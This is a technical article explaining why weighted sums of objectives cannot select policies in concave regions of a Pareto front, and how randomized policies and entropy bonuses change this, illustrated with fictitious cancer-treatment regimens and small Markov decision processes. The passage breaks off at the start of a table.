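# Weighted sums of objectives and non-convex Pareto fronts, with survival and side effects as the test case

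## Objectives, policies and the Pareto front

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that people judge on several measures, when a gain on one tends to mean a loss on another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding. It also mentions medicine, where a doctor wants a treatment to work with few side effects. Anyone who builds a computer system to make such choices has to supply a way of ranking the options. The usual way is to multiply each measure by a fixed weight and add the results, which gives each option a single score. This is simple and often works well, but some reasonable options never get the top score under any weights, and people disagree about what to do with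 them.

### Three regimens

Suppose a doctor can offer a cancer patient one of three regimens. The numbers are fictitious, and no trial lies behind them.

| Regimen | Patients who survive | Patients who escape severe side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (intensive) | 80% | 20% |
| B (intermediate) | 60% | 50% |
| C (mild) | 40% | 90% |

Higher is better in both columns. Of any two regimens, the one with better survival gives a lower chance of avoiding severe side effects, so each of the three could be the right choice for some patient.

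Now put survival on the horizontal axis of a graph and escape from side effects on the vertical axis. A sits at the lower right, C at the upper left, and B between them. Draw a straight line from A to C. Its midpoint is at 60% survival and 55% escape. B has the same 60% survival but only 50% escape, so it lies five points below the line. (Measured sideways, the line reaches 50% escape at about 63% survival, and B falls roughly three points short of that.)

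The dent at B is there because the same loss of survival gains more escape between B and C than between A and B. Moving from A to B lowers survival by 20 points and raises escape by 30. Moving from B to C lowers survival by another 20 points but raises escape by 40, so B lies below the line from A to C. If B offered 56% escape instead of 50%, it would lie above the line, and most of the trouble with weights would disappear.

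### Decisions over time, with several rewards

Treatment usually involves a series of choices. The doctor picks a dose, sees a month later that the tumour has shrunk or the blood counts have dropped, and picks again. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, conditions the patient can be in), a set of actions (treatments), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a probability for each starting state, and a reward after every step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

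In an ordinary sequential decision problem, the reward is one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines the multi-objective version by changing only the reward, which becomes a vector with one number for each objective.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value vector is the list of results that it produces on average:

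V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward vector after the first step, r₂ the one after the second, and so on. E is the average over all the courses the illness might take while the doctor follows π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a process that stops after a fixed number of steps, people typically add the rewards without discounting.

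The three regimens form about the smallest process of this kind, with one state, the newly diagnosed patient, and three actions. The process ends after one step with a reward vector. Its first entry is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, and its second is 1 if the patient escapes severe side effects and 0 if not. Each entry of the average reward vector is therefore a proportion of patients, and V(A) = (0.8, 0.2), V(B) = (0.6, 0.5) and V(C) = (0.4, 0.9). We can't work out from these averages how many patients on B both survive and escape severe side effects.

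Realistic processes have far more policies. A process with ten states and three treatments already has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random). Each one contributes a point to the graph.

### Dominance, front and hull

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, B dominates a new regimen D with 55% survival and 45% escape. The doctor can rule out D without asking what the patient cares about most, since anybody who wants more survival and fewer side effects will prefer B.

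A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. The front therefore depends on which policies are available, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines Pareto-optimality relative to a class of policies. A, B and C are all on the front here, but B is on it only because the class contains the three regimens and no policy that chooses among them at random.

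Dominance thins out the options but does not choose among the survivors. For that the doctor, or the software, needs a scalarization function, which turns a value vector into one number. The weighted sum, or linear scalarization, is the simplest:

score(π) = w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score. With equal weights, A scores 0.50, B 0.55 and C 0.65, so C wins. With a weight of 0.8 on survival and 0.2 on side effects, A scores 0.68, B 0.58 and C 0.50, so A wins. B comes second both times, and no other weights would put it first.

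The remaining term, convex hull, has two meanings. In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. For the three regimens, that is a triangle with corners at A, B and C. Roijers and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers on multi-objective decisions use the term more narrowly, for the policies that get the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. In this sense the hull contains A and C but not B. B is a corner of the triangle, but it is on the side facing the origin, so when more is better, no choice of weights gives it the highest sum. Writers on optimisation also call points like A and C supported, and points like B unsupported.

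### What "concave" means

When the aim is to maximise every objective, a concave region of the front is a stretch that dents towards the origin, below the straight line joining two other attainable points. B lies in such a region. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase this way in arguing against the thesis that maximising a single-number reward is enough for intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues write that solutions in concave regions can be optimal trade-offs, but that no linear weighting will favour them.

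Much of the engineering literature minimises instead, and there the same drawing gets the opposite name. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, studies two criteria, c₁ and c₂, that both run from 0 to 1 and that a designer wants to keep small. His "concave" test front is the curve

c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁²

which bulges away from the origin. When he ran through 99 settings of the weights, the weighted sum picked only the endpoints of this curve. His "convex" front sags towards the origin, and there weights do reach the points in between. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) also minimises, and has the same result for a concave front: weighted sums reach only the extreme solutions.

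The regimens show that the two conventions differ only in how they draw the front. If we count deaths and severe side effects instead of survivals and escapes, A becomes (20%, 80%), B becomes (40%, 50%) and C becomes (60%, 10%). The midpoint between A and C is now (40%, 45%). B has more side effects than that, so it lies above the line, away from the origin, and the dent in the front becomes a bulge even though the treatments are the same. In both conventions, "concave" describes the part of the front where weights fail, and a reader can identify a point there by checking whether it lies on the worse side of a line between two others.

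A concave utility function flattens out, so each further improvement counts for less than the one before. A treatment model can include such a function whatever the shape of its Pareto front.

### Why weighted sums are popular

Grand-Clément calls linear scalarizations "by far the most popular" for multi-objective decision processes. The main technical reason fits on one line, which Roijers and colleagues give in nearly this form:

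w · V(π) = w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ (w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + … ]

Sums and averages are linear, so the weighted sum of a policy π's values on the separate objectives equals its value in an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward after each step is the single number w · r. A designer can therefore apply the weights to the rewards before any planning or learning starts, then use any standard single-reward algorithm unchanged.

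Suppose a patient has two visits, with reward vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) and no discounting. With weights of 0.5 each, adding the vectors first gives (1, 1), which scores 1. Weighting each visit first gives 0.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 1. Another plausible rule scores a vector by the smaller of its two entries. Under this rule, adding first still gives 1, but scoring each visit first gives 0 and 0, for a total of 0. The order of operations now matters, so the visits can't be scored separately and then added.

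That would break the standard algorithms, which rely on the Bellman equation. This equation splits the value of a state into the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it, so an algorithm can work backwards from the end of treatment without recording how the patient reached each state. The split holds only if rewards add up over time, as they do under a weighted sum. For fixed weights, every ordinary process of this kind also has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so it can be written as a table that lists one treatment for each condition.

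Grand-Clément adds the condition that all the objectives share the same transition probabilities. They do in the treatment example, since survival and side effects happen to one patient in one course of illness. If the objectives were instead results under two rival models of how the disease progresses, finding the best policy could be very hard even with equal weights, because the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm).

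If all the weights are positive, a weighted sum also guarantees that the winning policy is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher score. A designer who uses positive weights therefore never ends up with a dominated regimen like D. The converse is false, since B is Pareto-optimal but does not win under any choice of positive weights.

The other reasons are practical. Frommann says weighted sums are popular in engineering because they are simple, smooth and direct to implement. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a project on recommending healthy food, uses fixed weights as a tractable starting point, on the grounds that approximating the whole front is typically infeasible for large catalogues. Weights are also fairly easy to fit to what people want. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits them by searching a region of possible weights, which shrinks as people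 say which of two outcomes they prefer. Even researchers who specialise in recovering the front often stay with weights. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues keep to linear scalarization while acknowledging that it cannot reach every part of a front. They attribute much of the poor coverage in practice to how the training combines the objectives, which is a separate problem from the one B poses.

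In medicine, *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (2017) scores a patient's final state with a weighted sum of terms for side effects and tumour progression, each weighted one half in the base case. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a planner for cancers of the digestive tract in *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization*. The planner searches for treatments with a high reward, which balances predicted response and survival against toxicity, among other things.

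Hayes and colleagues criticise how engineers design such rewards. An engineer assigns numbers to good and bad events, runs the algorithm, looks at the resulting policy, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that the attempted rewards produce. With the three regimens, an engineer who starts from equal weights gets C. As the engineer gradually raises the weight on survival, the result stays at C and then, at some point, switches to A. The engineer could reasonably conclude that no intermediate regimen exists.

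A patient might still want B. On A, four patients in five suffer severe side effects, and on C, three in five die. B is the only regimen on which at least half survive and at least half escape severe side effects. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with a similar choice. Two sites yield one mineral each, and a third yields both but less in total. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but a weighted sum may never rank that site first, whatever the prices. The owner or the patient may be making a mistake, the scoring rule may be wrong, or the list of available policies may be too short. What should a doctor, or whoever designs the doctor's software, do about B?

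## Why no fixed weights select a policy in a concave region

Before giving up on weights, a designer might hope that some untried setting would put B first. To check, let w be the weight on survival, so that 1 − w is the weight on escape from severe side effects. In percentage points, the regimens score

A: 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w

B: 60w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 10w

C: 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w

B beats A if 50 + 10w is more than 20 + 60w, which requires w to be below 0.6. It beats C if 50 + 10w is more than 90 − 50w, which requires w to be above 2/3. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B.

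| Weight on survival | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 90 | C |
| 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 65 | C |
| 0.6 | 56 | 56 | 60 | C |
| 7/11 (about 0.636) | 58.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | A and C tie |
| 2/3 | 60 | 56.7 | 56.7 | A |
| 0.8 | 68 | 58 | 50 | A |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 40 | A |

For most weights B comes second, but between 0.6 and 2/3 it comes last, even though one would expect a compromise to do well at those weights. B gets closest to winning at 7/11, where it trails both of the others by about 1.8 points.

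### The supporting line

The graph of the three regimens shows why this happens. For any given weights, all the points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. A higher score moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The winner is the last attainable point that the line touches as the score increases. Optimisers call the line in that final position a supporting line, and the points it touches supported points.

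Changing the weights changes only the steepness of the line. The steepness is w/(1 − w), the number of points of escape that make up for losing one point of survival. It is 4 when w, the weight on survival, is 0.8, and 1 when the weights are equal.

For B to win, both A and C must lie on or below some straight line through B. A is 20 points to the right of B and 30 points lower, so the line can fall by at most 1.5 points for each point of survival. C is 20 points to the left and 40 points higher, so the line must fall by at least 2 points for each point of survival. No straight line can meet both conditions. These two slopes correspond to the weights 0.6 and 2/3 found above. If B offered 56% escape instead of 50%, the line would have to fall by at most 1.8 and at least 1.7 points, and any slope between those limits would make B the winner.

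### A proof for any number of objectives

Take any k policies with value vectors V₁, …, Vₖ, and any fractions t₁, …, tₖ that are non-negative and add up to 1. The point

Q = t₁V₁ + … + tₖVₖ

is a convex combination of the k value vectors. Suppose that another policy, π, is worse than Q on every objective. Then for any non-negative weights that are not all zero,

w · V(π) < w · Q = t₁(w · V₁) + … + tₖ(w · Vₖ) ≤ the largest of w · V₁, …, w · Vₖ

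The first step holds because every objective with a positive weight adds less to the score of π than to the score of Q. The equality holds because a weighted sum is linear, and the last step holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So at least one of the k policies outscores π, though which one may depend on the weights.

Adding 55% of A's value vector to 45% of C's gives Q = (62%, 51.5%), which is better than B on both objectives, so A or C outscores B whatever the weights. Q is only a point of comparison, so the doctor doesn't need to be able to offer it. Whether a doctor could achieve Q by choosing randomly between A and C is a separate question.

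The proof does not depend on how the software finds its policy, so a better algorithm or more data would not help. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the result for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. If policies have to be deterministic, there may be no weights that make a given Pareto-optimal policy the best choice. The paper's counterexample has one state and one step, like the choice among the three regimens.

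### The two classical theorems

Two theorems describe what weights can do in general. The first, from the previous section, is that if all the weights are positive, any option with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If some weights are zero, the designer knows only that no other option beats the winner on every objective at once. For example, suppose a regimen E had the same 80% survival as A but only 10% escape. With all the weight on survival, E would tie with A for first place, although A dominates it.

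The second theorem concerns the attainable set extended to include every point that some attainable point dominates. If this extended set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, then every Pareto-optimal solution gets the highest score under some non-negative weights. This is because a Pareto-optimal point lies on the edge of the extended set, and a convex set has a supporting line (or, with more objectives, a supporting plane) at every point of its edge. The tilt of that line determines the weights. None of them can be negative, because the extended set continues without limit in the direction of worse results.

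For the three regimens, the extended set is a staircase with corners at A, B and C. It isn't convex, because the line from A to C runs outside it. It still wouldn't be convex if B offered 56% escape, but then each regimen would have weights that select it. So if the extended set is convex, each Pareto-optimal policy has weights that select it, but a designer with a short list of policies can't conclude from a lack of convexity that some policy has none. To tell whether a particular policy has none, the designer has to check whether some convex combination of the other policies beats it.

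The usual source for both theorems is Geoffrion's *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (1967), a RAND Corporation memorandum published as a journal article in 1968. RAND was advising the US Air Force, and Geoffrion remarks in the preface that most of the Air Force's optimisation problems had more than one criterion, and that analysts often rewrote them to have only one. His theorems differ slightly from the modern versions because he wanted to exclude some odd cases. He called a solution properly efficient if it is Pareto-optimal and there is a single number M such that whenever another option gains on one objective, it loses on some other objective, and the gain is at most M times that loss.

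Geoffrion proved that positive weights always give a properly efficient solution. With two objectives, his proof shows that M can be the larger weight divided by the smaller. Regimen A wins with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so M can be 4. Moving from A to B gains 1.5 points of escape for each point of survival lost, and moving from A to C gains 1.75, so both gains are within that limit.

He also proved a converse. If the set of options is convex and every objective is a concave function of the option chosen (one that flattens out), then every properly efficient solution maximizes the weighted sum for some set of strictly positive weights. An example from the memorandum shows the kind of point he wanted to exclude. The options are the numbers x from zero upwards, the first objective is x², and the second is −x³. Zero is Pareto-optimal, because any increase in x makes the second objective worse.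 But moving from 0 to 0.01 gains 100 times as much on the first objective as it loses on the second, and moving to 0.001 gains 1,000 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no positive weights select zero.

With a finite number of policies, there are only finitely many ratios of gain to loss, so one is the largest and every Pareto-optimal policy, including B, is properly efficient. No fixed weights select B because the three regimens do not form a convex set of options.

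By 1997, the failure of weighted sums on non-convex Pareto fronts was well known. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for it, then addresses a different complaint that engineers had made even about convex fronts.

### Uneven spacing and sudden jumps

Das and Dennis explained why evenly spaced weights often do not give evenly spaced solutions. On a smooth front without dents, the weights set the tilt of the line and so select the point where the front has the same slope. Where the front bends sharply, its slope changes a great deal over a short distance, so many different weights lead to nearly the same solution. Where it is almost straight, a small change in the weights moves the solution a long way. An even spread of solutions therefore often requires very unevenly spaced weights.

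Frommann's convex test front, on which weights can reach every point, has the formula

c₂ = (4/3) × [1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4]

Its steepness falls from 8/3 at one end to 1/3 at the other. These values correspond to weights on c₁ of about 0.73 and 0.25, and any weight outside that range selects an endpoint. Of the 99 settings he ran, 52 are outside the range or on its edge, so more than half of the runs just repeat the same two endpoint designs.

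In reinforcement learning the imbalance can be worse. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used a game in which a submarine looks for ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The objectives are to reach a treasure quickly and to get a valuable one. They set the treasure values so that the front had no concave regions and each of the ten Pareto-optimal policies could be selected by some choice of weights. Even so, a large part of the range of weights selected the same policy, and the others were selected only in narrow intervals.

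A designer could also miss the improved version of B that offers 56% escape, because it wins only when the weight on survival is between about 0.630 and 0.643. A designer who tries weights in steps of 0.05 gets C at 0.60 and A at 0.65, and never sees B. To the designer, this looks the same as the original problem, in which no weight selects B. With small enough steps, the designer would find the improved B but still not the original one.

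A tiny change of weight can also cause a large change of policy. With the original regimens, a weight of 0.63 on survival selects C and a weight of 0.64 selects A. Survival rises from 40% to 80%, and the proportion of patients who escape severe side effects drops from 90% to 20%. I doubt that any doctor or patient could say with confidence which weight was right. On Frommann's concave front, the choice switches from one end of the curve to the other as the weight passes 0.5.

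When there are only a few policies, some jumps are unavoidable because the selected policy has to change at some weight. With the improved B, the selection would change from C to B and then from B to A. A concave region combines these changes into a single jump that skips the policies inside it.

### Why retuning does not fill the gap

An engineer who adjusts the weights by trial and error gets C when the weight on survival is below 7/11 and A when it is above. Further trials only locate the switch more precisely.

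Van Moffaert and colleagues automated a careful version of this search. Their algorithm finds the best policy at each extreme of the range of weights, then tries the midpoint, and keeps halving any interval whose two ends give different policies. For the three regimens, it would find C at 0.5, A at 0.75, C at 0.625 and A at 0.6875, closing in on 7/11 without producing B. They note that the algorithm may refine such a boundary forever. At exactly 7/11, A and C tie, but no tie-breaking rule would select B, which is still 1.8 points behind.

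Changing the units does not lead to B being chosen either. If the designer counts each survival as two points instead of one, the new score ranks the regimens exactly as the old one would with a different w. Adding a fixed bonus to one objective raises all three scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. The designer could also set separate weights for each patient, which may be a good idea for other reasons, but every patient would still get A or C, even if the patients chose the weights themselves.

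A patient who prefers B would have a problem even if weights were easy to interpret, because no weights express that preference. To select B, the designer has to change the form of the score, for example to a Chebyshev score, which depends on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. People often blame this sort of trouble on the difficulty of choosing weights, which is a real but separate problem. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes that difficulty at a food-delivery company, where software has to balance objectives such as cost and service quality. The weights are hard to interpret because the result also depends on the scales and units of the objectives, and tuning them can take many expensive runs and still not give the decision maker what they want.

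### Dents in structural design

The three regimens are invented, so they don't show whether dents turn up in practice. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) looks for dents in topology optimization, which uses software to decide where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. The structures were simulated, and each test had two objectives, both to be minimised.

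The paper's simplest test was a truss, a framework of bars, with three possible layouts of two, four or eight bars. The aims were to use little material and to keep compliance low, which measures how far the structure gives way under a load. No bar could be thinner than a set minimum. The problem is convex for each layout on its own, which made it possible to compute the front exactly. The combined front was neither convex nor continuous. As the volume of material falls to about 0.07 in the paper's units, all the bars of the eight-bar truss reach the minimum thickness, and the best layout becomes the four-bar one, which is noticeably less stiff. At about 0.055 the four-bar truss reaches its own minimum, and the two-bar layout becomes the best.

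By the proof above, some of these trusses are not optimal under any weights. One example is a four-bar truss only slightly lighter than the lightest eight-bar one. It is Pareto-optimal because no other truss that light is as stiff. But the eight-bar truss is much stiffer for slightly more material, so the line from it to a still lighter four-bar truss passes on the better side of this design. De Weer and colleagues attribute the breaks in the front to the minimum thickness. Without it, the eight-bar layout would remain the best throughout and the front would be smooth.

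The next test was a cantilever, a beam held at one end, with material limited to half the available space. The objectives were the beam's compliance under a vertical load and under a compressive one. Thirty weight settings produced a cluster of designs where the front bends sharply and left a gap in its nonconvex region, where the best design changes from an eight-bar shape to a two-bar shape. Combining the results of all the methods tested gave a few undominated designs in that region, but not enough to determine whether the front is continuous there.

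A gap in their results does not always mean that the front is concave there. When they minimised volume and compliance with 100 different weights, one set of designs had a large gap at around 73% of the full volume. They attributed this partly to their solver, which finds designs that no small change would improve but can miss a better design with a quite different shape. A slight change of weight could lead the solver to a different family of shapes.

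De Weer and Deckers (2026), in *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, point out that weights fail to recover the concave part of a front only when the solver finds the true optimum of the weighted sum. A solver that stops at a local optimum may return a point in the concave part. This cannot happen with the three regimens, because the software can score all of them and B never scores highest.

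## The view that weights are enough once policies may randomise

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) drew researchers on multi-objective decisions into a public argument about weights. Silver and colleagues proposed that an agent could develop intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, by maximising a single-number reward. They claimed that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse attitudes. They also preferred this formulation to specialised ones for several objectives, arguing that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

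Vamplew and colleagues argued the reverse of the last point: methods for lists of rewards are the general ones, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also objected that no linear weighting gives the highest score to a solution in a concave region, such as B, and that no single number can represent lexicographic preferences, such as those of a patient who compares survival first and considers side effects only to break a tie.

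The lexicographic objection matters less when there are finitely many policies to choose from. A weight of 0.99 on survival picks A from the three regimens, and it also picks A over regimen E, which has the same survival but more side effects. The lexicographic patient would make the same choices. (Risk-averse attitudes lead to scalar rewards that are not weighted sums, which is a different defence of the original claim.)

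The objection about concave regions is harder to answer, because the proof in the previous section holds for all weights. But that proof compares B with a point Q between A and C, and B is Pareto-optimal only if the doctor can't offer Q. A defender of weights can accept the proof and say that the list of policies should have included Q.

### A value set without dents

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set if the process has finitely many states and actions, later rewards are discounted, and policies may choose at random. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, so the probability of each treatment depends only on the patient's present condition. By the second classical theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy then has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights. Researchers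 had believed for more than a decade that the value vectors of stationary policies form irregular shapes, and this was the main reason for thinking that weights miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

A stochastic policy gives regimens A, B and C with certain probabilities, and its value vector is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. The possible value vectors fill the triangle with corners A, B and C, and the Pareto front becomes the straight line from A to C. The doctor can now reach Q by giving A with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45, and this policy dominates B.

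So B is no longer on the front, and the theorem does not provide weights that select it. A patient who cares only about these two averages has no reason to want B.

### Why the set is convex

With a series of treatments, the result is less obvious. This month's treatment affects which condition the patient is in next month, so averaging the probabilities in two policies does not generally average their results. The shorter of the two proofs that Lu and colleagues give avoids this problem by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of state and action occurs:

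x(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ p₁(s, a) + γp₂(s, a) + γ²p₃(s, a) + … ]

Here pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the patient is in state s and receives treatment a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. The value vector is then

V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions

where r(s, a) is the average reward vector for that combination. This is linear in x, so averaging two occupancy measures averages the two value vectors.

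It remains to show that the average of two occupancy measures belongs to some policy. The entries of an occupancy measure can't be negative, and for each state s′ they have to satisfy

total of x(s′, a) over all a = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ × total of x(s, a)P(s′ | s, a) over all s and a

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after treatment a. In words, visits to a state come either from patients who start there or from patients who arrive from some state. These conditions are linear, so if two lists of numbers satisfy them, any average of the two does as well. Conversely, any list that satisfies them comes from a stationary policy, which chooses treatment a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s. (If the total is zero, the patient never reaches s and any choice will do.) The occupancy measures therefore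 form a convex set, a fact that Lu and colleagues credit to work by Kallenberg in 1983, and so do the value vectors.

A policy that achieves the average of two policies' outcomes can be quite different from one that averages their rules. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula for the case where two deterministic policies differ in one state and the objectives are long-run averages. Suppose one policy treats every relapse with a strong drug, the other uses a mild drug, and they are otherwise the same. Patients spend 20% of all months in relapse under the first policy and 60% under the second. To achieve the average of these outcomes, patients would spend 40% of all months in relapse, with 10% of all months on the strong drug and 30% on the mild one. A doctor who wants this result would therefore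 give the strong drug in a quarter of relapse months rather than half.

The result does not depend much on how the rewards add up over time. Qiu and colleagues proved a version for processes with a fixed number of steps. In that setting the value set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and strictly positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Luo and Pappas found the same shape for long-run averages, assuming that the process settles into a single recurring group of states under every stationary policy. They also showed that policies that remember the whole history can't reach any additional value vectors. Grand-Clément gives a sufficient condition for stationary policies to attain the whole front in a broader class of problems.

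The case for weights also extends to people who don't want to use a weighted sum. Luo and Pappas proved that if a score always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the policy with the best score lies on the Pareto front, even if the score is nonlinear. Suppose a patient scores each policy by multiplying its survival and escape percentages. The best policy gives A with probability 1/7 and C with probability 6/7, for 45.7% survival and 80% escape. This policy is also optimal for a weighted sum with a weight of 7/11 on survival. So for someone who judges policies by their average results, every reasonable choice is optimal under some weights.

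### A process with two states

Lu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a process that has two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half. The agent has a 50% chance of staying in its current state whichever action it takes. In the first state, action a earns (1, 5) and action b earns (5, 1). In the second state, a earns (10, 1) and b earns (5, 2).

Suppose the process starts in the first state. The first step counts in full, and all later steps together count for ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, which the two states share equally. The value vector is therefore 1.5 times the average reward in the first state plus 0.5 times the average reward in the second. This gives the following results for the four deterministic policies:

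| Action in first state | Action in second state | Value vector | Weights on the first objective that select it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | b | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) | none |

The last policy has the same problem as B. None of the other three policies dominates it, but no weights select it, because it lies below the line from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2). If the agent may randomise, it can always take a in the second state and take a with probability 5/12 in the first. This produces (10, 4.5), which equals the last policy on the first objective and is better on the second.

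The example also illustrates Lu and colleagues' other proof, which works directly with changes to a policy. If the agent chooses each action with probability one half in both states, the value vector is (8.25, 5.25). Changing the probabilities in only one state always improves one objective at the expense of the other. But if the agent takes action a with probability 0.6 in the first state and always takes it in the second, both objectives improve, to (8.9, 5.6). Lu and colleagues proved that whenever a policy is not optimal for any weights, small changes in several states together can move its value vector in any direction. This would be impossible for a policy at the bottom of a dent, because its value vector could not move in some directions, so the front has no dents.

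### Optimal but tied

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each Pareto-optimal policy, but Lu and colleagues explain why a designer who uses those weights will usually not get that policy.

In the two-state process, almost every weight selects one of the three corners of the front, all of which are deterministic policies. The compromises between them lie on the two edges. At a weight of exactly 1/2, every policy on the longer edge scores 7.25, and at exactly 1/6, every policy on the shorter edge scores 7.75. Because the policies on the edge tie, the designer gets an arbitrary one of them, and a slightly different weight gives a corner. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which makes a corner even more likely.

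The same thing happens with the three regimens. At w = 7/11, A and C tie, so every mixture of the two has the same score. An even mixture, with 60% survival and 55% escape, is optimal at this weight, but so are A and C. Qiu and colleagues describe such solutions as less controllable, since the designer can't use the weights to choose which one the software returns.

A requirement on one objective doesn't remove the tie if the software turns the requirement back into a weight. Suppose the doctor wants the highest possible survival while at least 55% of patients escape severe side effects. The answer is the even mixture, with 60% survival. Now suppose the software maximises

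survival + 4/7 × (escape − 55)

in percentage points, which has the same ratio of weights as w = 7/11. The best score is 60, which is the correct survival rate. But A also scores 80 − 20 = 60, even though it leaves only 20% of patients free of severe side effects.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the tie includes every possible policy. An agent moves among a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which divides its time equally among the three places.

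Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in a region, which may differ between the two regions. If the reward is less than 1 in both regions, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If the reward in one region is more than 1 and higher than in the other, the agent stays in that region forever. Neither policy meets the requirements. If the reward is 1 in all three places, the right policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that never leaves the first region.

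Their solution is to keep changing the weights while the agent operates. The weight on a region rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent enough. In their simulation, the agent switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and never settled on equal probabilities. Its long-run share of time in the region still came to one third. This makes weights work, but they are no longer fixed. The method suits an agent that can make up for a shortfall later, but not a single patient, who gets either A or C and can't average the two over time.

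If the process is fully known, a designer can also find the edges without searching through weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) note in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that sampling weights makes it nearly impossible to find some of the faces between corners. Their algorithm uses weights once to find a first corner, then moves along the front from corner to corner, which is manageable because the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. In the two-state process, moving from (12.5, 2) to (6.5, 8) changes only the action in the first state. An agent that always takes a in the second state and takes a with probability 7/8 in the first gets exactly 7.25 on both objectives. Someone still has to specify that target, because weights alone don't determine it.

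### Rounding the edges

Lu and colleagues repair the tie by changing the rewards slightly. At each step they add the same bonus to every objective:

new reward vector = r(s, a) + αH(π(s)) × (1, …, 1)

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state, −Σ p ln p, where the p's are the action probabilities. It is 0 when the policy is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number α sets the strength of the bonus. Entropy is strongly concave, so the bonus bends the flat edges of the front outward. They proved that each choice of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the new front is optimal for some choice of weights.

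For a one-step choice, such as the one among the three regimens, the best policy gives each regimen with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 2 percentage points, raising the weight on survival from 0.63 to 0.64 raises average survival from about 57% to 62%. Without the bonus, the same change raised it from 40% to 80%, so the bonus lets the designer use the weights to adjust average survival more gradually.

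The price is that the policy is no longer quite optimal for the original objectives. These are the results at w = 7/11 for three strengths of the bonus:

| α (percentage points) | Given A | Given B | Given C | Survive | Escape severe side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
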